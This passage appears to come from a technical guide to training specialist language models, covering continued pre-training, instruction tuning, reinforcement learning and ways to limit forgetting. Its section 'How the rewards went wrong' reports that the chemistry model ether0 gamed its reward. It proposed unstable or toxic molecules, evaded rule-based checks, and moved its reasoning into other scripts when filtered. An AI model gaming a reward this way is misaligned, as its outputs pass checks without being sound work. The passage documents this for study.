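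De Haan and colleagues had trouble finding the peak learning rate for AstroSage-8B. Some early runs learned too little, and in others the updates grew out of control and ruined the model. Part of the problem was that the Frontier supercomputer limited jobs of that size to 12 hours. To finish in time, the team used 1,472 processors at once, each working on three passages of 8,192 tokens. One step therefore covered about 36 million tokens, and two passes through the corpus would have taken only about 180 steps, so each step had to change the weights a lot. The team chose the highest rate at which training stayed stable, $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, reached after a warm-up of 40 steps.

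Dialpad's peak learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 75 times lower. The right rate depends on how much text each step covers, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and copying a rate from another project is risky. Gu and colleagues used a tenth of the rate from their original pre-training, a rule that is easier to apply to other projects when the original rate is known.

Developers can judge when to stop training by measuring the loss on a held-out sample of domain text, which starts to rise once memorising outweighs learning. The loss on the training text is unsuitable because it keeps falling while the model memorises. AstroMLab also checked whether the loss dropped suddenly between one pass through the corpus and the next, which would suggest that the model had memorised text from the earlier pass. The 70B run had almost no such drop, so 2.5 passes did not seem to be too many.

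A developer also needs to measure general loss and performance on the real task at regular intervals. Gu and colleagues found that general loss could rise and then recover, so a check early in the run may overestimate the final damage.

### Rewriting a small corpus

A model can be trained on a fact many times and still fail to use it, because next-token training can tie the knowledge to a particular wording. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "The blue valve releases pressure from tank 4." The model learns to predict "tank 4" after "The blue valve releases pressure from", but gets no practice at predicting "the blue valve" when asked how to release pressure in tank 4.

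In a large archive, many papers describe the same important result in different ways, which partly solves this problem. In a small private corpus, a fact may appear only once. A developer can have another model rewrite it as questions, summaries, explanations and comparisons, which state it in several wordings and directions. The rewrites also have to connect related facts from different documents, or they will only be many versions of isolated sentences.

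AstroSage-8B's training included large-scale rewriting, though mostly during instruction tuning. De Haan and colleagues had a model write more than 11 million question-and-answer pairs from the papers in the corpus. A language model then rated each pair for correctness, relevance, overall quality and whether a reader could understand it without the paper. The team checked a small number of the ratings by hand and kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect ratings. The team also generated a summary of every paper.

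These pairs may have contributed a lot to AstroSage's knowledge, but the experiment can't show how much. The team reports no version trained without them, and the model had already been trained on the papers during continued pre-training. Automatic rating can also miss plausible errors, which then become training data.

One part of the rewriting failed. The team generated many variously worded questions about each paper's title, date, catalogue number and first author, hoping that users could refer to papers by number. After six passes through the instruction data, the model still couldn't reliably name the first author from a paper's number. The team suggests that more passes or a higher learning rate might help. But the task is unusually hard because the number gives no clue to the name and few other papers mention the two together, so retrieval suits this kind of fact better.

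### Adding the data during the original pre-training

All the methods so far train a finished model on specialist text. In 2026, researchers tested whether including that text from the start of training works better. They called the common belief that late training is the cheapest way to build a specialist model "the finetuner's fallacy".

The researchers used three specialist collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. For each collection, they pre-trained several 1B-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. One model's data was all general text, while the specialist collection made up 0.1% to 5% of the data for the others. At 5%, the collection repeated about 33 times. They then trained every model on the specialist text alone, stopping when loss on held-out specialist text was lowest. This last stage, which the researchers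 call fine-tuning, was a form of continued pre-training because it used ordinary next-token training on specialist text.

Early exposure lowered the final domain loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, even though models with and without it finished with the same specialist training. These differences are small, but getting them in other ways would take a lot of compute. The music model with early exposure needed 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens to match the best result of the model without it. On proofs, a 1B model with early exposure beat a 3B model without it. Early exposure also raised accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 6 percentage points.

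The models trained on specialist text early also forgot less general text during the final stage. They started that stage with a lower domain loss, so their weights needed to change less. The researchers think the surrounding general text also kept them from memorising the specialist text. A model that had already been trained on the music data 33 times still overfitted less in the final stage than a model training on it for the first time.

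Replay, which mixes general text into the final stage, did not reproduce this benefit. The researchers repeated the music experiment with 0%, 10% and 20% general text in that stage. Replay at 10% helped the model without early exposure, but its loss on music remained well above that of the early-exposure model without replay. They don't know exactly why, but replay brings back general text after the model has formed, whereas early exposure affects how the model represents the specialist text.

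The advantage was largest for material that general text covers poorly. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain from early exposure rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced the Japanese text in pre-training from 10% to 0.1%. With very small collections of 3 million or 30 million tokens, however, a long pre-training run repeated the text so often that the model began to memorise it. Adding the 30-million-token collection only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training worked better.

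A hospital that wants a specialist model can't apply most of these findings, because it has no say in how Meta or Google trained the model it downloads. The experiments also compared small models with equal amounts of pre-training, so they don't show that a 1B model the hospital trained itself would beat an open model with far more pre-training. The researchers estimate that a 1B model with early exposure becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3B model after processing roughly a trillion tokens, which only heavy users will reach. For a company that trains its own general models, though, adding valuable specialist data early costs little and seems to work better than saving it for the end.

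### AstroSage-70B from corpus to score

AstroSage-70B started from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and used an improved version of the 8B model's corpus. The developers repaired inconsistent characters and removed repeated text that the PDF conversion had introduced. They also added general web text as replay, with a different sample for each pass. *AstroMLab 4* doesn't give the share of replay, so other groups can't copy the mixture or compare it with the predicted ratios.

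Continued pre-training took 2.5 passes over the training data and about 168,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The developers scaled the learning rate to match the rate per token that Meta had used for Llama. The loss jumped early in the first pass, and they adjusted the learning rate by hand several times before the loss began to fall steadily.

Instruction tuning then took two passes and about 43,000 GPU-hours. The largest part of the data was a public NVIDIA collection with worked reasoning in science, mathematics and code. The developers added general instructions and their own astronomy questions. The paper gives the share of astronomy questions as 22.0% in one place and about 30% in another. After this stage, the model could either answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

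Finally, the developers merged their model with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, giving theirs a weight of 85% and Meta's 15%. Their method works on the differences between models. It takes the model from the end of continued pre-training as a reference point and adds part of what separates each of the other two from it:

$$W \approx W_{\text{CPT}} + 0.85\,d_1(W_{\text{SFT}}-W_{\text{CPT}}) + 0.15\,d_2(W_{\text{Meta}}-W_{\text{CPT}})$$

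$W_{\text{CPT}}$ denotes the weights after continued pre-training, $W_{\text{SFT}}$ the weights after instruction tuning, and $W_{\text{Meta}}$ the weights of Meta's model. The functions $d_1$ and $d_2$ randomly drop some of the differences and scale up the rest to compensate. Here $d_1$ kept 90% of the differences and $d_2$ kept 50%. The method also discards changes that would move the same weight in opposite directions.

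The developers tested the resulting model on 3,846 of AstroBench's 4,425 questions, after using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove those that only a reader of a particular paper could answer.

| Model | Score on 3,846 questions (%) |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 |
| AstroSage-8B | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6 |
| AstroSage-70B | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 89.0 |
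| GPT-5.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.3 |

AstroSage-70B answered about 250 more questions correctly than Llama 3.1 70B, far more than chance would explain. This gain combines the effects of every training stage, so it can't all be attributed to continued pre-training. Better general instruction tuning probably doesn't explain it, because Llama 3.3 70B, a later general model from Meta of the same size, scored only 0.1 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B. The two AstroSage models gained similar amounts, 6.2 and 6.5 points, so the larger one kept its initial lead.

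AstroSage-70B is roughly level with the general models of late 2025. With this many questions, the 95% margin of error on each score is about one point, so the small differences around 89% mean little. General models have improved quickly on this test, from 77.8% for GPT-4 to 85.1% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for GPT-5. The comparison in *AstroMLab 4* stops in late 2025, and a model from 2026 may well have passed AstroSage.

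AstroSage's clearer advantage is cost. Its developers estimate that it is 35 to 75 times cheaper to run than the three flagship models it matches. Processing the whole archive of astrophysics preprints would cost about $1,000 with AstroSage-70B and $10,000 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. These estimates exclude the 211,000 GPU-hours of training. If a GPU-hour cost $1, for example, an organisation would have to process the archive about 23 times to recover the training cost by using AstroSage-70B instead of Gemini 3.0 Flash.

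### What the astronomy score measures

AstroBench mainly tests recall. Most models did no better with their reasoning modes switched on, and the developers of AstroSage think this is because few of the questions need several steps. Two astronomers on the team scored about 68% on samples of around a hundred questions from the original test, without references and at about 30 seconds per question. Astronomers specialise within their field and look things up, so this comparison shows how broad the test is rather than that a model with 89% is a better astronomer.

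*Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) makes a similar criticism of AstroBench and instead uses astronomy olympiad problems, which require long derivations. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of scientific reasoning models, lists AstroSage-70B as the only one specialised in astronomy, but the evidence it cites for the model's strength also comes from question answering. More recent work, such as *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), uses open-ended problems.

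De Haan and colleagues tested AstroSage-8B more broadly. In a blind comparison on 15 cosmology questions, three people preferred its answers to those of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 73% of cases. The researchers also ran six general benchmarks, covering instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. Before merging, AstroSage-8B did worse than Meta's model on five of the six. Merging in 25% of Meta's model recovered much of the loss and left a notable deficit only in instruction following.

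Merging also raised the 8B model's astronomy score, so the team checked whether merging had added astronomy knowledge. They trained the unmerged model on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test, and it scored almost as high as the merged model. The unmerged model already had the knowledge but needed practice giving answers in the required format.

*AstroMLab 4* reports no general benchmarks for the 70B model, so the published results can't show whether it kept its general abilities or whether the added replay protected them better than the 8B recipe did. The model's developers say that general models are probably still better at complex mathematics and general problem-solving, but that in their informal tests the 70B model was better at recalling astronomy and connecting astronomical concepts.

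## Teaching the model to use its knowledge in judgement

A model that has read a field's literature can still answer questions about the field badly. *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in chemistry. The best general models of early 2025 scored better than human experts on tests of chemical knowledge, but they struggled to count the oxygen atoms in a molecule and proposed implausible ring structures.

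Recall also varies with the prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this on a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google base model, with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. For 24% of the questions, the model's preferred answer was right with every set. For 36%, none of the 170 answers was right. The model could answer the other 40% only some of the time, so there was a lot of room to improve it without adding facts.

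### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning gives the model practice at using what it knows to write answers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this stage teaches the format of answers and the basic ability to follow instructions.

For expert work, the examples also need to cover the forms that real questions take. A model trained only on tidy exam questions may do worse when a user leaves something out or adds irrelevant details. The training questions for ether0 used 81 templates. In the last stage of training, another model reworded 75% of the problems, and about half of the rewordings included distracting information.

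The examples can show the reasoning steps too. Research papers often leave out routine checks because their readers already know them. A pharmacist looks at a patient's other medicines before approving a new one, but an article about the new medicine doesn't need to describe that check.

Finally, the examples teach the model how to express its verdict. Two doctors can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether to call it "high risk" or "moderate risk". The developer therefore has to define each label before collecting answers, or the model will learn a mixture of the doctors' own definitions.

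### Who writes the answers

Experts are the best source of training examples when the verdict depends on something that isn't in any general model's training data, such as how much risk a particular hospital accepts. But they are slow and expensive, and they tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. A stronger model can write far more examples, as one did with the millions of astronomy questions for AstroSage-8B. A sensible compromise is to have experts decide the verdicts and check a sample of the explanations a model drafts.

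Answers from a stronger source can harm the model trained on them if they contain facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from a pre-trained model working from memory and from the same kind of model given retrieved documents. The answers written with documents made the fine-tuned model less factual.

The model itself can also rework the expert's answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's answer in the prompt and asked the model to write its own. On a test of choosing the right software command, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the cases alone and 100% with the expert's answer in the prompt. The high score isn't surprising, since the model had been given the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid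 in all of them. They then used these answers to guide on-policy distillation, which trains the model on its own attempts.

Developers have no standard figure for how much general instruction data to keep. Astronomy questions made up less than a third of AstroSage-70B's instruction data, while ether0, which was trained only on chemistry, lost its ability to hold a conversation. That loss may be acceptable in a model that only has to return a molecule or a label. If the model has to talk to users, the developer should try several proportions and measure both its specialist and its general ability.

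### Facts that are new to the model

Specialist instruction data often contains facts that the model never learned. To study the effect of such facts, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, then asked it other questions. They looked for hallucinations, which here means wrong factual answers, particularly to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning.

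The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. In the most extreme case, after 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell to 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes through well-known facts. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

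Most of this harm came late in training. When the researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the model trained only on unknown facts still scored 95.6% on the well-known questions. Removing the unknown facts from mixed sets also prevented most of the harm without lowering the best score.

Later studies found the effect in more realistic settings. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites experiments on long-form answers and on individual claims within instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the overall share of new facts matters less than whether one type of fact is entirely unfamiliar. It also reports that adding known facts late in training reduces the harm. So a hospital's training examples might be risky if every question about its local drug codes is new to the model,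 even if most other questions are familiar.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. One explanation is that training on unknown answers teaches the model to guess. Another is that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already holds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations with invented facts, some about things with realistic names, such as an imaginary city called Bergadena, and others about random codes. If guessing were the problem, both kinds should do harm. The facts with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while even a million facts about random codes did almost none. This is good evidence for interference, although the experiments used short facts and models of 8B parameters or fewer.

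Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered the model's accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak.

- **If the model doesn't need the new facts,** the developer can train only its attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it scored 93.1% on the other known facts, against 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.
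- **If it does need them,** the developer can add a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier version. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

LoRA's results, by contrast, were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The penalty reduced the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7, and attention-only training reduced it to 0.9.

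A developer can check for unknown facts by asking the model each training question several times before fine-tuning. If an example depends on a fact the model never produces, the developer can remove the example or put the fact in the prompt, so the model learns to reason from the fact instead of memorising it. Facts the specialist must recall are probably better taught through continued pre-training, in several wordings. However, these experiments compared only kinds of fine-tuning, so they don't show that continued pre-training avoids the interference.

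### Borderline cases and "cannot tell"

A model can learn more from examples it is unsure about than from the easiest ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of PaLM 2 only on facts it always got right and another only on facts it sometimes got right. The second version was more accurate overall (43.6% against 40.5%), especially on other uncertain facts (69.9% against 60.1%), and almost as accurate on well-known ones. The experiment tested recall, but a model probably also needs practice on judgements it finds difficult.

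Some cases are borderline because experts disagree about them. Suppose seven of ten pharmacists would call the doctor about a prescription and three would dispense it. If the training set includes all ten verdicts and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "call", the average loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The model learns how divided the experts are. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, and the model learns to be certain about a case that divided the experts. A single verdict is still right when the disagreement came from a vague rule and the developer has since clarified it.

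"Cannot tell" is the correct verdict when the case lacks a fact that any expert would need. A useful way to teach this is to write each such case twice, with and without that fact. Nothing else differs, so the model has to use the fact to get both verdicts right. Without such pairs, the model may learn to say "cannot tell" whenever a case is short or oddly worded.

The model may also be unable to judge an answer because it lacks the knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to PaLM 2 and replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". The change affected both right and wrong answers.

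| Result per 100 test questions | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 43 | 36 |
| Wrong | 57 | 22 |
| Not answered | 0 | 41 |

The new labels prevented about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones. That is an excellent trade-off if a wrong answer could injure someone, but less attractive if a user can easily check the answer. Accuracy on the questions the model answered also stayed at 61.8% after much longer training, whereas the version trained on the original answers got worse. The labels describe what one model knows, so a developer who changes the base model has to make them again. Otherwise, the new model will learn to refuse questions it could have answered.

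### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Written examples show the model what a good answer looks like. Reinforcement learning lets it try many answers, which works well when software can check them with little computation. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used this method to build ether0. The team started from Mistral Small 24B, an instruction-tuned general model, and did no continued pre-training on chemistry.

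The preprint lists 640,730 training problems, while the conference version of the paper gives 577,790. The answer to every problem is a molecule or a reaction, written in a notation called SMILES that spells out a structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The main tasks and their checks were:

| Task | How software checks the answer |
|---|---|
| Write the structure for a chemical name | Compares it with the known structure |
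| Propose a molecule with a given formula and groups of atoms | Counts the atoms and looks for the groups |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Estimates solubility with a predictive model and checks which parts changed |
| Predict the product of a reaction | Compares it with the recorded product |
| Propose a one-step way to make a molecule | Predicts the product with another model and checks that the ingredients are on sale |
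| Choose a molecule by safety, scent or another property | Compares the choice with experimental results |

An answer usually earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. For each problem, the model wrote a group of four or six answers, and the training method compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

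If one answer in four is correct, its $A$ is about 1.73 and each of the others has an $A$ of about −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This could happen for up to 90% of the problems in a batch. The team therefore kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it, which considerably raised the share of useful problems.

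The team began with 14,021 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and shortened by Mistral. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, so the team kept examples with wrong answers too, since the model only had to learn to reason and to answer in the right format at this stage. The team then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialists, and fine-tuned a single model on 186,010 of the specialists' correct responses. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all the tasks and took four days on 384 GPUs.

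The model started training on one task without any written examples and scored 0% for the first 100 steps. It then got a few answers right by chance and improved from there. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but they can be very rare if the model makes enough attempts.

The finished ether0 model beat the general models, chemistry models and human experts it was compared with on every open-answer task. The experts had drawing software but no internet access, and the general models date from mid-2025 or earlier. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. In predicting reaction products, ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a model built only for that task, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions from a different dataset. It stayed below 30% when the team retrained it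 on ether0's smaller dataset.

Despite these gains, ether0 was poor at recalling common names for compounds and did badly on ChemBench, a standard chemistry test. Reinforcement learning had taught it to work with molecules, but it still lacked many of the facts a chemist would know.

### How the rewards went wrong

The reward measured only what the software could check, so some answers passed without being good chemistry. When a problem asked for a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model added peroxides, which are often unstable. To make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, which are often toxic. The team tried to prevent this with handwritten rules, predictive models and a score for how much a molecule resembles a drug, but the model learned to get around them.

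The team then required every ring and small cluster of atoms in an answer to appear in at least one molecule that chemists had already made. This worked better, though it rules out some valid new structures. Even so, the model began to overuse nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but drug designers usually avoid. The team removed answers with these groups from the fine-tuning data for several tasks. They also gave a bonus to correct answers without them in the last 50 training steps.

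The checker can also be wrong. ether0's reward judged proposed ways of making a molecule with the Molecular Transformer, which predicted only 64.1% of the products in the reaction test. It may have been more accurate on these synthesis problems, because the team built them from standard reactions. But a model trained this way learns to propose reactions that its checker accepts, and some of those may fail in a laboratory.

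The reward did not require ether0's reasoning to be readable, and the reasoning became stranger as training went on. The model invented words such as "reductamol" and mixed in other languages. After another model filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters, ether0 began using Cyrillic ones, so the team added a filter for non-Latin scripts. Removing bad reasoning from the fine-tuning examples also raised test accuracy by a few percentage points.

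Reinforcement learning can use expert verdicts in the same way, by rewarding the model when its label matches the expert's. But with only two labels, a guess is right about half the time, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. An answer such as a whole molecule is much harder to guess.

### One case written three ways

A 71-year-old woman takes warfarin, which thins the blood. Her doctor prescribes the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a urine infection, and her record contains no plan for extra blood tests. The pharmacist has to choose between "dispense", "call the doctor" and "cannot tell". A developer could write the training answer in any of these forms:

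| Form | Training answer | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Call the doctor. | To connect cases like this with the verdict |
| Label with reasons | Call the doctor. Co-trimoxazole can strengthen warfarin and cause serious bleeding, and nobody has planned extra blood tests. | To give the verdict and then justify it |
| Reasoning, then label | She already takes warfarin. Co-trimoxazole slows its breakdown, so she could bleed more easily. Extra blood tests could make this safer, but her record has no plan for them. Call the doctor. | To work through the relevant facts before choosing |

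The model writes one token at a time, so its written reasoning can affect the label only if the reasoning comes first. Training on reasons that follow the label may still help, since they adjust the same weights, but the model might also learn to write convincing justifications for wrong verdicts.

Longer answers also change what the loss measures. If the label takes 3 tokens and the reasons take 60, the label makes up less than 5% of the tokens the loss averages over. The model can then lower its loss mostly by copying the expert's prose style. A developer can give the label tokens more weight, but should still choose between versions of the model by the accuracy of their verdicts rather than by their loss.

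To test whether reasoning helped, Narayanan and colleagues removed it from the examples they had used to combine ether0's specialists and trained a second model on the answers alone. The model with reasoning did better on most tasks. Its advantage was largest when it had to build a molecule with a particular formula or particular groups of atoms, which takes counting and checking. It was smaller for translating chemical names and predicting reactions, and there was no clear benefit for completing a molecule or changing its solubility.

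This is useful evidence for putting reasoning before the answer when a case has several steps to check. It is weaker evidence about expert verdicts, because most of ether0's answers were molecules. The experiment also didn't test giving reasons after the answer, so it can't show whether doing so improves accuracy over giving a label alone.

When accuracy is similar, the choice may depend on how much text the model has to generate. A label takes a few tokens, while ether0 could write up to 4,096 for one answer. For the pharmacy, a developer could write a few hundred cases in all three forms, fine-tune the same model on each and compare the verdicts on new cases. Label-only training is the sensible choice if it doesn't make serious mistakes more often than the others. If it misses cases where two harmless facts are dangerous together, the reasoning is probably worth the extra time.

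## Keeping general abilities during training

Most specialist models need to keep more general ability than ether0, which could no longer hold a conversation. A hospital's model, for example, has to follow instructions, write clearly and handle questions its training examples didn't cover. Developers can protect these abilities in several ways, and the right choice depends partly on why the model is forgetting them.

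### Why models forget

A language model uses many of the same weights to recall drug names, write German and follow instructions, so a change that improves one ability can damage another. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent this, because its loss measures only how well the model predicts the new text. If a training step makes the model slightly better at predicting a company's documents and much worse at following instructions, the loss still goes down.

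Limited capacity makes forgetting worse. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a modern language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A model that has filled most of this space during pre-training has to overwrite something to learn anything new. They tested this by training very small models on English and Spanish, then training them further on Spanish alone while penalising changes to their old predictions. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on about 17,000 lost some English whenever its Spanish improved.

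Developers often train small models for a very long time to make them as good as possible for their size, so this matters in practice. A 7B model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, the most that Olmo 3 used, would have about 840 training tokens per parameter. That is between the two extremes in the experiment, so it's hard to say how much more such a model could learn without forgetting. At the same pre-training loss, larger models forgot less, which is a reason to start from a bigger model if the budget allows.

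Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but took more training steps to reach the same result. Below a certain rate, halving it again doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting any further.

A model forgets more when it trains on text it would not have written itself. Suppose a model can already explain a drug interaction correctly in two plain paragraphs, but the expert's answer is one sentence full of abbreviations. Training on that answer adds no new facts, but it changes many of the model's predictions to match the expert's style. Those changes can also affect how the model responds to requests unrelated to drugs.

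### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For two models $P$ and $Q$ predicting the next token $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a" and the model can continue only with "kidney infection" or "renal infection". The original model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training on medical papers, the new model gives "kidney" 0.1 and "renal" 0.9. With the original model as $P$ and the new one as $Q$, the divergence is

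$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.80-0.29=0.51$$

If training had changed nothing, the result would be zero. The result also depends on the order of the models. With the new model as $P$, the same example gives 0.37.

The gap between the two directions grows as the new model's probability for "kidney" approaches zero. Forward KL, which puts the original model first, then rises without limit, while reverse KL, which puts the new model first, never passes 0.69 in this example. Forward KL therefore penalizes a model heavily for no longer producing outputs that the original would, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for producing outputs that the original would not.

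### Replay and its loss

With replay, the developer adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the specialist text, and $L_{\text{replay}}$ is a loss on general text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the general text counts. If $\lambda$ is 10, a rise of 0.01 in the replay loss adds as much to the total loss as a rise of 0.1 in the new-task loss.

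A developer can calculate the replay loss in two ways. The simpler way is to use cross-entropy again, which trains the model to predict the next token of the general text. The other is to run a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and use the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and those of the model being trained. This trains the model to keep predicting the general text as it did before, rather than to learn the text itself.

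Marek and colleagues first tried replay on a 2M-parameter model that learned four tasks in turn, such as adding two three-digit numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each old task collapsed as it learned a new one. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task prevented the forgetting entirely, without any stored data from the old tasks.

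They then pre-trained a 205M-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty preserved the model's general abilities best, and text the model had generated itself worked about as well as the real pre-training data. Replay with cross-entropy was only slightly worse.

Most developers start from someone else's instruction-tuned model and have never seen its pre-training data. To generate replay text from Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers gave it only the start-of-document marker and let it continue. Despite its instruction tuning, the model produced text that resembled web pages, including a report of a medical trial and Python code. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general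 knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on these tests, and it worked equally well with Llama's own text and with the public training data for Olmo 3.

The choice of loss mattered much more here. With cross-entropy on the Olmo data, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. The researchers suggest that cross-entropy forced Llama to learn more unfamiliar text on top of the Verilog. The KL version is therefore the better choice for a developer without the original pre-training data, although running the frozen copy takes extra computation.

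Replay also let the researchers train faster by using a high learning rate, without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes. But replay did not increase the models' capacity. When the researchers applied a strong KL penalty to the most heavily trained small models, some failed to reach the target on the new text after 100 passes through it.

The Llama experiment provides little evidence about instruction following, because all three tests were multiple choice. Thinking Machines tried to protect that ability by replaying chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, using ordinary cross-entropy, but no proportion of chat preserved the model's original instruction-following score. In a separate test, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, and its instruction following still got worse.

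That result seems strange, since training a model on its own answers should not change it. Thinking Machines' explanation is that any small batch of answers differs by chance from the model's average output. Training pushes the model towards those differences, and after enough steps the training answers no longer match what the model would write. A KL penalty should be less affected, because it compares the probabilities of every possible token instead of rewarding the one that happened to come up. It would be worth trying on Qwen, but Thinking Machines tested a different remedy.

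### What LoRA protects

Many developers expect LoRA to reduce forgetting because it freezes the original weights. Thinking Machines cites a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, whose title states this view.

In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This was a single test on a 205M-parameter model, and every method used the same low learning rate of $10^{-5}$. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the comparison may have been unfair. But the result fits the earlier ones from Thinking Machines and Kaplan and colleagues, where LoRA also failed to prevent forgetting.

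LoRA limits how the weights can change, but this is only loosely related to how much the model's answers change. A small change to an important weight can alter thousands of answers, while a large change elsewhere may have no visible effect. A developer who uses LoRA therefore needs to measure forgetting as carefully as they would without it, and may also need replay.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

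In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 3B. They trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six general benchmarks. Because the learning rate and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of versions and compared each method's best results. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the general scores stayed nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning reached similar skill but lost general ability, most severely in mathematics.

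This is because a task usually has many correct answers. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, even if they are far from what it would write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so training strengthens correct answers it was already fairly likely to give.

To study this more closely, the researchers used a small image network that they could train many times. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then on digits alone. In the second stage, the network only had to identify whether a digit was even or odd, so any even number counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting by how well it still recognised clothes.

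The KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes ($R^2 = 0.96$), whichever training method was used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, which may help to explain LoRA's mixed record. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would change the network's predictions least and fine-tuned it on those. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training method.

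This would let developers estimate the damage to every other ability by looking only at the new task. But the relationship was weaker in language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for Qwen in the same paper.

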